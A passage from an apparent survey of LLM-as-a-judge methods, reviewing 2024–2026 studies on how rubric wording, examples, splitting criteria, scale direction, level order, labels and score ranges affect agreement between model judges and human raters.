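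So the judges of 2024 needed little more than a criterion's name to assess familiar qualities. But a "full rubric" combines several things, which later studies tried to separate.

### Examples and added context

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of a judge given an edited rubric with those of people who had used the original. One task was scoring student essays from three school assignments, which have an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as organization and word choice (13 criteria across the three assignments). The other was checking how well chatbots followed 50 instructions, with five answers to each. Three experts had given each answer an overall score and answered yes/no questions about the parts of the instruction.

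The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of item pairs that judge and human put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. The table gives tau for the separate criteria, and the figure for essays is an average over 13 criteria.

| Task and judge | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion | One call per criterion, plus context and examples |
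|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4o | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Essays, Llama | 0.574 | 0.603 | 0.598 |
| Instructions, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Instructions, Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Huynh and colleagues never added context without examples, so the last column shows only the joint effect of the two. GPT-4o's agreement on essays rose on all 13 criteria, by 0.05 on average. Llama gained nothing overall, and neither judge gained much on instructions. The tasks may differ because the examples were more relevant for essays. The sample essays answered the same assignment as the essay under review and had scores on the same criteria, while the sample answers in the instruction task came from different instructions with different questions.

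More examples did not always improve agreement. The original rubrics for overall essay scores came with 10 to 18 graded essays. Reducing these to one good, one middling and one poor essay lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 0.437 to 0.387 on one assignment and from 0.695 to 0.687 on another, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on the third. Only the sample essays for the first two assignments came with explanations of their scores, so the explanations may have mattered more than the number of essays. For the overall score on instructions, going from no examples to three raised tau from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama, though neither gain was statistically significant.

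An example can also be a few words inside the criterion. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts write 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, such as requests to compare two products or summarize recent studies. Nine experts then checked 303 reports from three AI research tools against these criteria, and the paper compares their verdicts with those of LLM judges under different versions of the criteria. It measures agreement with macro F1. For each possible verdict, this score combines how often the experts agree when the judge gives that verdict and how often the judge gives it when the experts do, then averages the results over the verdicts. With yes/no verdicts, a coin toss scores about 0.5.

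| Reports from | Criterion without examples | With short human examples | After a model's rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Adding a few relevant examples to the criteria in parentheses, as in "(e.g., ...)", raised agreement by one to three points. When a language model expanded the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by about 20 points, to little better than guessing.

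Sharma and colleagues conclude that precise criteria work better than elaborate ones. The drop is so large that the rewrites probably changed what the criteria required, a possibility they also mention. If a rewrite adds a condition that the experts never applied, a judge that follows it will disagree with them. The experiment is therefore a reason to check rewritten criteria, but it doesn't show that judges struggle with long ones.

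Examples carry a smaller version of the same risk, since a judge may treat them as a checklist. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with a rule in its judge prompt. Under that rule, an answer that mentions only cramps still meets a criterion that asks for the side effects of iron tablets "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation".

### A constructed example

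The following case is invented, and the scores are guesses at what a competent judge would give. A shop does not refund opened headphones, but exchanges them within 14 days of delivery. A customer has opened a pair that doesn't fit and asks whether she can send them back and how long she has. The shop could judge its chatbot's reply by either of these criteria:

| Version | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Vague | The reply is helpful (1 = not helpful, 5 = very helpful). |
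| With anchors and examples | The reply agrees with the returns policy and answers everything the customer asked. 1 = misstates the policy (e.g., promises a refund on opened headphones). 3 = agrees with the policy but leaves a question open (e.g., offers an exchange without giving the deadline). 5 = agrees with the policy and answers every question, however briefly. |

Two possible replies would plausibly change places:

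| Reply | Vague | With anchors |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry they don't fit! We can't refund opened headphones, but we'd love to exchange them for another model. Just pack them in the original box with your receipt. Would you like me to suggest a pair? | 5 | 3 |
| We don't refund opened headphones. You can exchange them up to 14 days after delivery. | 3 | 5 |

Under the vague criterion, the judge has to decide what "helpful" means, and it could reasonably reward warmth and practical detail. But the longer reply omits the deadline, and a customer who relies on that reply could lose her exchange. With the anchors, this omission lowers the reply's score.

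They also remove tone from the score. If the shop cares about tone, the second version's scores are more predictable but measure the wrong thing. The example in the middle anchor could also mislead a judge, which might look for missing deadlines and overlook a reply that fails to say who pays for postage. The shop could check for this by grading some replies itself, or try to make the criterion clearer before it has any human labels, which a later section discusses.

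### Splitting a criterion

The anchored version still combines accuracy and completeness, so the shop might split it into two criteria. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric-based judging, scores criteria separately by default. One reason is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. Separate scores also show which criteria a judge applies unreliably.

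The instruction-following task in Huynh and colleagues' study gives the cleanest comparison because the same experts provided both overall scores and yes/no answers. Splitting the judgment into yes/no questions did not help. GPT-4o reached a tau of 0.536 on overall scores without examples and 0.464 on the yes/no questions, even with a separate call for each question. Llama's figures were 0.470 and 0.445. The experts' own overall scores agreed with their share of "yes" answers at only 0.534, so people evidently don't form an overall opinion by counting satisfied requirements. A judge could therefore answer each question correctly and still rank the responses differently from the experts' overall scores.

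On essays, GPT-4o's overall scores agreed with its scores on the separate criteria at 0.75 to 0.88, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for people. Huynh and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has a consistent idea of essay quality. It could equally be a halo effect, in which the judge bases its score on every criterion on one general impression. The comparison with people doesn't show which explanation is right, because the human overall scores and criterion scores came from different people, who would be expected to disagree somewhat.

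The number of criteria the judge handles in one call can matter more than the split itself. In the instruction-following task, putting all the questions in one call cut tau from about 0.45 to 0.17, because the judges answered "yes" to nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with medical and scientific questions, where grouping the criteria lowered accuracy in seven of eight comparisons. Grouping also made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more lenient, especially on criteria in the first part of the list, while the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so accuracy here measures agreement with other models rather than with people.

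Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, did use human labels and tested newer models. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items. Each pairs one yes/no criterion with either a research report (about 7,000 tokens on average) or the record of an AI agent's work on a programming task (about 49,000). For the reports, grouping criteria in one call made little consistent difference. For the programming records, all six judges in this test did worse once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Evidence about an agent's behaviour may lie anywhere in a long record, and a judge with five criteria has to search it for five different things. GPT-4o's nearly identical results on essays suggest that for short texts, the saving from a single call may be worthwhile with a strong judge.

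Huynh and colleagues also argue that complex criteria lower agreement. They point to the first essay assignment, whose overall rubric has many interacting parts. GPT-4o's tau for the overall score was 0.437, slightly lower than for four of the five separate criteria. On the other two assignments, which had simpler rubrics, its tau was higher for the overall score than for most of the separate criteria. But Llama's tau on the first assignment was also higher for the overall score (0.576) than for the separate criteria (0.477 to 0.559). The assignments also differ in topic and graders, so this is weak evidence that complexity lowers agreement.

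After a split, someone has to choose how to combine the results. For essays, Huynh and colleagues used Pareto dominance, where one essay beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. For instructions, they calculated the share of "yes" answers. Sharma and colleagues gave each criterion a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for mistakes, and divided the weighted total by the sum of the positive weights.

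These rules can produce different winners even when every verdict on the criteria is correct. Suppose the shop checks whether a reply agrees with the policy (weight 5), is polite (1) and offers further help (1). Reply A meets only the first criterion, and reply B meets only the other two. B wins by share of "yes" answers, 2/3 to 1/3, but A wins by weight, 5/7 to 2/7. Neither wins under Pareto dominance. Huynh and colleagues attribute some of the lost agreement to their cautious rules, which is plausible, but they did not rescore the same verdicts under other rules to measure the effect.

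### Does the judge respond to the criterion?

Agreement with people is only indirect evidence that a judge has applied the criterion. Peng and colleagues give an example condensed from a real case. A user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key, but the assistant's hidden instructions forbid this and also forbid mentioning the rule. The assistant refuses but mentions the rule. The criterion is whether the assistant avoided revealing its hidden instructions. The judge answers "yes" because the assistant protected the key, which is good behaviour but not what the criterion covers.

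Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether verdicts depend on the answer at all. They used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria that doctors wrote for each one. Four small models answered the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B judged whether each answer met its criteria. Bagaria and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion's text alone.

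The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model wrote the answers. Guessing would give 0.50. Longer criteria and those containing words such as "fail" and "not" were more likely to receive a negative verdict.

This shows that the criterion's text helps predict the verdict, but a perfect judge could produce the same result because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose 90% of answers recommend seeing a doctor when they should, and only 10% give the correct dose of a drug. A classifier that recognises the two types of criterion can correctly predict a perfect judge's verdicts 90% of the time without seeing an answer. A useful control would be to train the same classifier on human verdicts and see whether those are less predictable. Bagaria and colleagues did not do this, and they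 acknowledge that they have not established a causal effect.

Bagaria and colleagues changed the inputs directly in two further experiments, which are better evidence. In the first, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote pairs of answers, one to satisfy a criterion and one to violate it. The judge told them apart correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs, got them the wrong way round in 17.8%, and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. A judge that tossed a coin for each answer would get 25% right and 25% the wrong way round, so this judge was responding to the answers, but only weakly. Some of the failures may have occurred because Mistral didn't write the answers as intended, although the researchers inspected the pairs by hand.

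In the second experiment, the answer stayed the same and Mistral reversed the criterion. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of answers from Gemma and 32.2% of answers from Llama. Nearly all the remaining verdicts were "not met" both times. Bagaria and colleagues count these as failures, but some could be correct. For example, if a criterion requires recommending a vaccine and its reversal requires advising against it, an answer that never mentions the vaccine meets neither.

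The judge in these experiments is also a small model from 2024. On Peng and colleagues' research reports, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, about the same as the human annotators' 94.5% against the final labels. Even Qwen3.5-9B, a small 2026 model, reached 88.1%. On programming records, the best judge, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4%, compared with 90.5% for people. Strong judges can therefore apply a clear yes/no criterion about as well as a trained person. Peng and colleagues had removed ambiguous criteria, so the result is weaker evidence about criteria like "helpful".

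Judges still make two main kinds of error. They accept partial evidence as satisfying the whole criterion, or they add requirements that the criterion doesn't contain, such as a particular wording. Telling the judge to be strict or flexible does not reliably fix either. On programming records, a prompt requiring explicit and complete satisfaction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, the strongest judge in the comparison, by 9.2. A prompt allowing equivalent wording lowered five of the six scores. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to such prompts, but Kimi's loss does not fit that pattern well.

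### Fixing the interpretation

Criteria with several levels leave more room for interpretation, and LLM judges tend to interpret them in similar ways. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave identical criteria to three fast 2026 models and to Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a two-level disagreement four times as much as a one-level disagreement. On all seven datasets with graded criteria, the judges agreed more with one another (0.38 to 0.70) than with the human labels (0.18 to 0.53).

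The judges fell furthest short of human raters on essays by learners of English. The three LLM judges matched the human label in only 14% to 30% of cases, whereas a single human rater matched the other raters 51% of the time. On most of the datasets, the judges gave lower scores than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch wrote their own versions of the criteria for the judges, while the raters had used the original instructions, so the raters may have followed conventions that the judges were not given. *PReMISE* (2026), a framework for auditing rubrics, warns that judges can agree on a flawed reading of a rubric, which may have happened here.

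*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RULERS, a three-stage method that tries to keep a judge's interpretation of the criteria constant. It is for judges that users can't retrain.

In the first stage, a language model turns the human rubric into a specification with a few broad qualities, 20 checklist items, descriptions of the score levels and rules about evidence. For school essays, one item is whether the writer states a clear position, and another is whether the writer explains how the evidence supports it. The program reuses this specification unchanged for every essay, so the judge doesn't reinterpret the rubric each time.

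In the second stage, the judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence. It has to quote a sentence to show a clear position, but can point to a paragraph to show organization. A program checks that each quotation appears at the location the judge cites. The program then adds up the marks for each quality, divides by the maximum and converts the result to the rubric's scale. Five items marked 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 6/10, which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

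The third stage adjusts the results to the way people use the scale. Hong and colleagues take 200 texts with human scores and fit a regression that predicts those scores from the judge's results. They then match the two distributions:

$$\hat{y} = F_Y^{-1}\big(F_Z(z)\big)$$

Here *z* is the regression's prediction for a new text, *F<sub>Z</sub>* gives the share of predictions at or below that value, and *F<sub>Y</sub>*<sup>−1</sup> gives the human score at the same position in the human distribution. A text whose prediction is higher than 70% of the others receives the score at the 70% point of that distribution, rounded to a whole number. The method therefore rarely gives a 6 if people rarely do.

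In one essay, a student urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a programme that took aid overseas after the Second World War. The judge gave it a 2 for its clear position, quoting "I think that you should defineatly join the Saegoing Cowboys", and a 1 for spelling and grammar, quoting "oppurtunity of a lifetime". The four broad qualities scored 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the final stage turned these into a 4, matching the human score. The program confirmed that all eight pieces of evidence appear in the essay, but it doesn't check whether they support the judgments.

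Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with four other methods on four datasets, using four judges. RULERS agreed most closely with human scores in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and judge, all except the two Llama judges on summaries. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The second column is for scores the judge gives directly from the rubric, and the third is for those same scores after the final adjustment.

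| Dataset | Direct score | Direct score, adjusted | RULERS | RULERS without quoted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 | 0.683 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 | 0.374 |
| Essays by English learners | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 | 0.509 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 | 0.561 |

Adjusting the direct scores closes between a third and a little over half of the gap to RULERS. Requiring evidence adds 0.02 to 0.05, which is small compared with the margins of error, though the gain appears on every dataset. Letting the judge reinterpret the rubric for each text lowers results by slightly more, 0.02 to 0.07. The full method uses more than three times as many tokens per school essay as direct scoring.

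The comparison with adjusted direct scores is not quite fair, however. The regression uses a single number for direct scoring, but for RULERS on school essays it uses the four quality scores, the judge's confidence and the essay's length. Longer school essays usually earn higher marks, so length alone could improve the predictions, even though the rubric doesn't mention it. Some of the 0.17 advantage on school essays may therefore come from information outside the criteria. Running the regression on the direct score and the essay's length would show how much.

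## Changing the rating scale and the order of its levels

The numbers on a rating scale are only labels for descriptions. In the shop's prompt, 5 stands for "accurate and complete" and 1 for "misstates the policy". If the prompt swapped the two numbers, a judge that follows the descriptions would swap them in its ratings, and its verdicts would stay the same. Replacing the numbers with letters or listing the levels in another order shouldn't change its verdicts either. But a judge that always treats 5 as the best rating would still give 5 to an accurate and complete answer, which would now mean that the answer misstates the policy.

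### Reversing the scale

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score the same texts with two versions of each prompt. In one version 5 meant "excellent", and in the other 1 did. They converted the reversed scores back to the usual direction:

$$\tilde{s} = (s_{\min} + s_{\max}) - s$$

A score of *s* on a reversed five-point scale converts to 6 − *s* on the original scale, so a 2 counts as a 4. On a ten-point scale, it converts to 11 − *s*.

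They also ran the normal prompt a second time to get a repeat baseline. The deficit is the agreement between the two normal runs minus the agreement between a normal run and the converted reversed run:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

This is the same subtraction that JudgeSense uses for rewording, with the sign reversed so that a loss of agreement is positive. The judges ran at temperature zero and wrote out their reasoning before each score.

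| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench (1–10) | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
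| GPT-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

SummEval is a set of news summaries, and BiGGen-Bench has a separate rubric for each task. JudgeBench tests whether answers are correct, and RewardBench combines helpfulness with safety. In 30 of the 35 combinations, the deficit is above 0.02, the level that Kim and colleagues treat as large enough to matter. MT-Bench has the largest deficits for most judges, but scores can also change in more ways on its ten-point scale, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

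The figures for the OpenAI judges are less certain than the others. On JudgeBench, GPT-5-mini's agreement was 0.833 on repeats and 0.817 after reversal, which would correspond to 50 and 49 matches out of 60. If the sample was 60, the difference of 0.017 is a single answer.

Kim and colleagues conclude that larger models are no safer, because Qwen3.5-122B has a larger deficit than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks. This comparison is a weak test of size because the 122-billion-parameter model uses only about 10 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 27-billion-parameter model does.

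The repeat baseline changes the picture most for two of the judges on SummEval:

| Judge | Two normal runs agree | Normal and reversed runs agree | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |

Reversing the scale changes 18% to 19% of the scores for both Gemma and GPT-5.4. Gemma changes about 2% of its scores when the prompt stays the same, so the reversal accounts for most of its changes. GPT-5.4 changes about 14% of its scores even with the same prompt, so the reversal adds only about 4 percentage points. Gemma has the second-highest raw agreement of the seven judges but the second-largest deficit.

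This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is four times as faithful to the descriptions, because noise shrinks this kind of difference, as the calculation for rewording showed. The cut-off of 0.90 that Bellibatlu and colleagues use for repeat agreement would exclude GPT-5.4's result. A developer who scores each text once would see about as many changes from either judge after a reversal. The remedies differ, though, because Gemma's scores are stable as long as the scale stays the same, while GPT-5.4's would need repeated runs.

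A reversed prompt might also produce noisier scores than a normal one, which would inflate the deficit. Kim and colleagues checked this for GPT-4o mini on part of SummEval by also running the reversed prompt twice. The two normal runs agreed on 90.2% of scores, the two reversed runs on 86.6%, and a normal and a reversed run on 65.0%. Using the average of the first two figures as the baseline, instead of the normal runs alone, lowers the deficit only from 25.2 to 23.4 points.

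Six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on SummEval for consistency, which requires checking a summary's claims against the article. Deficits were larger for coherence and relevance, which require an overall impression. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges depend less on the numbers when they have something definite to check. The pattern has exceptions, including a large average deficit for safety on BiGGen-Bench, where the criteria are fairly explicit.

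### Averaging over both directions

Kim and colleagues propose scoring each text in both directions and averaging the two scores. If a summary gets 4 on the normal scale and 1 on the reversed one, the 1 converts to 5 and the final score is 4.5. This doubles the number of calls to the judge.

Averaging raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.003 to 0.040 over a single normal run in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark. On the three benchmarks that use the scores to pick the better of two answers, it raised accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations, by at most 3.3 percentage points.

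These results also suggest that most of the changes under reversal are small. If a judge often ignored the reversal, it would give an excellent text 5 both times. The second 5 would convert to 1 on the original scale, so the two scores would average 3. A terrible text would also average 3, so averaging would remove much of the judge's agreement with people.

But any two runs contain more information than one, even when both use the same scale. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the mixed average with the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs, using the four open-weight judges on all five benchmarks. The mixed average was not clearly better than both alternatives in any of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark. With Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, for example, it beat two normal runs by 2.8 points but two reversed runs by only 0.2. Gemma seems to judge these answers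 better when 1 is the top score.

Averaging over both directions is therefore useful mainly when nobody knows which one works better for the judge. A developer with human labels can find out, and could then use the second call to repeat the rating in the better direction.

### The order in which the levels appear

A rubric with score anchors usually lists them from 1 to 5. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) points out that pointwise scoring with such a list resembles a multiple-choice question, because the judge reads five options and picks one. The judge may therefore favour certain positions in the list. Judges show the same position bias when comparing pairs of answers, which the next section covers.

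This bias is hard to see in ordinary scores. If a judge often picks the fourth option, the texts may simply deserve a 4. Xu and colleagues separate the two explanations by balanced permutation, in which the judge scores each text with ten different orders of the same five levels:

| Direction | Orders |
|---|---|
| Forwards | 12345, 23451, 34512, 45123, 51234 |
| Backwards | 54321, 43215, 32154, 21543, 15432 |

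Each number keeps its description, and only its position in the list changes. Across the ten orderings, every score appears in every position twice. A judge that rates a text 4 regardless of the order will pick 4 all ten times, which means it will pick each position 20% of the time. Any consistent departure from 20% is position bias.

Xu and colleagues tested six open-weight judges and found that the direction of the bias depends on the model. On SummEval, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while Gemma-3-27B picked the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-120B picked each position close to 20% of the time. A fixed order from 1 to 5 will therefore push some judges towards low scores and others towards high ones.

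To measure the practical effect, they ranked four candidate outputs for each prompt twice, by average score over the ten orders and by average score over ten runs in the usual order. The two rankings had different top candidates on 15% to 29% of prompts for MT-Bench, 16% to 36% for a similar set of chatbot questions and 26% to 41% for SummEval.

Position bias probably explains only part of this. GPT-OSS-120B has almost none, yet its top candidate changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Ties are a likely reason. Ten runs in the same order at temperature zero return nearly the same whole number each time, so several summaries may tie for first with a score of 4. Ten different orders give averages such as 4.1 and 3.9, which break the tie. Still, using a judge with a single order to choose the best of several outputs can make the choice close to arbitrary.

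Compared with ten runs in the usual order, averaging over the ten orders raised the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.083. The gains were generally larger for strongly biased judges. Ten random orders worked about as well as the balanced set, and three orders gave about 70% of the gain. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%, but this comparison favours reordering because repeats at temperature zero are nearly identical. Repeats with random sampling would have been a fairer control.

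Changes to the prompt helped less. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect on the bias, and writing the levels as continuous prose instead of a list increased it by about a fifth. Adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third, the largest reduction among the five changes tested.

The order of the criteria also affects the scores when a judge rates several in one call. Xu and colleagues moved each criterion through every position and found a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B's average engagement score for stories was 0.52 points above its overall mean when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. For some criteria, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions reached 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Scoring each criterion in its own call avoids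 this problem.

### Letters, Roman numerals and scored reference answers

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed the labels as well as the order. They replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals, and compared each judge's scores with its scores under the usual prompt. The table shows the share of scores that changed and the rank correlation with human scores for two of their five judges on BiGGen-Bench.

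| Prompt | GPT-4o: changed | GPT-4o: correlation | Qwen3-8B: changed | Qwen3-8B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (1 to 5) | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Levels in random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letters | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

Li, Dou and colleagues describe nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores as corrupted when the rating levels are listed from 5 to 1, but the correlation with human scores rose slightly. The changed scores moved by only 1.1 points on average, and many must have moved closer to the human scores. A large share of changed scores therefore shows that a judge is unstable, but not that the new prompt is worse.

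The study did not measure how often scores change between identical runs, so the effect of the labels alone is smaller than these percentages by an unknown amount. For a rough comparison, GPT-4o mini, a related model, changed about 6% of its BiGGen-Bench scores between identical runs in the scale-reversal study.

Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as letters or a descending list, and warn against random orders, which they say tend to lower every judge's accuracy. Their results don't support this advice well. GPT-4o's correlation on BiGGen-Bench was highest with a random order. Letters raised DeepSeek-V3's correlation on the same benchmark but lowered it for three of the other four judges. Most of the differences are only one or two hundredths, so there is little reason to expect a format that helps one judge to help another.

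Reference answers had a much larger effect. Researchers at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group began the study after using a judge to score a financial advice assistant. They had found that adding one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers. The benchmarks already had reference answers worth 5, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to produce answers for levels 1 to 4. One model wrote the answers, and the other checked that they fitted the descriptions of their levels.

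A reference answer with a score from 1 to 4 pulled the verdicts of several judges towards that score. A reference answer with a score of 5 changed 35% to 49% of scores, depending on the judge and benchmark, which was more than the new labels changed. But it didn't pull scores towards 5 in the same way, and it gave some of the highest correlations with human ratings. With a 5-point reference answer and a majority vote over three runs, GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.605 on BiGGen-Bench, compared with 0.567 for a single run without the reference answer.

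Li, Dou and colleagues liken the full-mark answer to the reference texts that BLEU and ROUGE use. The full-mark answer contains everything a good answer should, so the judge can look for what is missing. An example that scored 3 shows only one of many ways to be mediocre, and it may be easier for a judge to copy that score than to work out what the example has in common with the answer under review.

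### Favourite numbers

Judges also use some numbers more than others, whatever they are scoring. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models before and after alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. The models rated translations on a scale from 0 to 9. Before alignment, their scores were spread out. Afterwards, the scores clustered around 8 for many language pairs, even though human scores were distributed differently for each pair. The aligned models still agreed better with people in most cases, so going back to unaligned models would not solve the problem.

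Another way to find which numbers a model tends to produce is to ask it for random ones. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) did this with five small judges. Llama 3.1 8B tended to produce numbers near the top of the range, Gemma 2 9B produced numbers near both ends more often, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral 7B usually tended towards 1. These tendencies changed with the range and with the task described in the prompt.

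They then used these preferences to correct the judge's scores. Where *P*(*y*) is the probability of number *y* in the random draws and *U*(*y*) is the equal probability it should have, the correction is

$$B(y) = \log U(y) - \log P(y)$$

The program adds a multiple of *B*(*y*) to the judge's internal score for each number before converting those scores to probabilities, so a number the model overuses becomes less likely. When the random-number prompt included the task description, the correction raised the average rank correlation with people's ratings from 0.344 to 0.380 for summaries, but only from 0.130 to 0.138 for the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Most of the judges gave too many 3s on the helpfulness task but had shown little bias toward 3 when drawing random numbers, so a general bias toward certain numbers is only part of the problem.

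### Which range is best?

If judges have favourite numbers, moving the scale should change how well they do. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept five levels and changed only where the numbers start. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings of coherence on SummEval:

| Scale | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
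| 0–4 | 0.245 | 0.452 | 0.384 |
| 1–5 | 0.370 | 0.468 | 0.309 |
| 2–6 | 0.355 | 0.313 | 0.257 |
| 3–7 | 0.349 | 0.336 | 0.426 |

Both Qwen judges did best on the familiar 1–5 scale, and Llama did best on 3–7. On the 2–6 scale, Llama gave most summaries a 4, which leaves little information for ranking them. These are large effects for a change that adds no information, but the judges are small, and nobody has repeated the test on the strongest current models in these studies. (A later section covers a scale centred on zero.)

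Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared wider ranges. Twelve graduate students and six judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, which in terms of variances is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

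The measure divides the variation between items by the sum of that variation, the variation due to stricter or milder raters, and all remaining variation. Unlike rank correlation, it falls when a judge scores every item too high. The table compares the judges' average score with the people's average score.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
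| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Li, Zhao and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best scale overall and 0–10 the worst. But 0–5 leads 0–100 by only 0.013, and each row except the last has just 25 items, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

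The poor result for 0–10 may also be due more to the human raters than to the LLM judges, because the humans changed scales too. The six male raters agreed with one another less on 0–10 (0.836) than on the other scales (about 0.90), while the judges agreed with one another slightly more. From 0–5 to 0–10, the judges' agreement with the men fell from 0.839 to 0.751, but their agreement with the six female raters fell only from 0.831 to 0.805.

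The study also doesn't show that a scale should have few levels, because it allowed fractions on all three scales, so a judge could give 3.7 out of 5. Xu and colleagues did test the number of levels, using two, three, five and nine. For five of their six judges, position bias, the tendency to favour a place in the list, was lowest with three or five levels. Gemma-3-27B's bias was about twice as strong with nine levels as with five. But a scale with less position bias could still agree less well with people.

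The studies disagree on the best scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues favour 0–5 in general, but their MT-Bench items did best on 0–10 and their sentence pairs on 0–100. Fujinuma's results depend on the model. Sato and colleagues found that changing the range reduced the overuse of certain numbers more than raising the temperature or recalibrating the scores did. They have no rule for choosing the range and recommend tuning it like any other setting. A scale from 1 to 5 is a reasonable place to start. However, scores from different scales are not interchangeable, even after conversion to a common range. When Li, Zhao and colleagues compared each judge's scores across the three scales, the average agreement was 0.958 for moral choices but only 0.740 for MT-Bench answers. Some of that disagreement is random variation between runs, because the judges ran at temperature 1, and the study had no repeat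 baseline to measure it.

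## Changing the order of the candidate outputs

Many LLM judges change their preference when the two answers in a pairwise comparison swap places, even though the order has nothing to do with the answers' quality. Similarly, many judges favour certain positions in a list of score levels.

### The swap test

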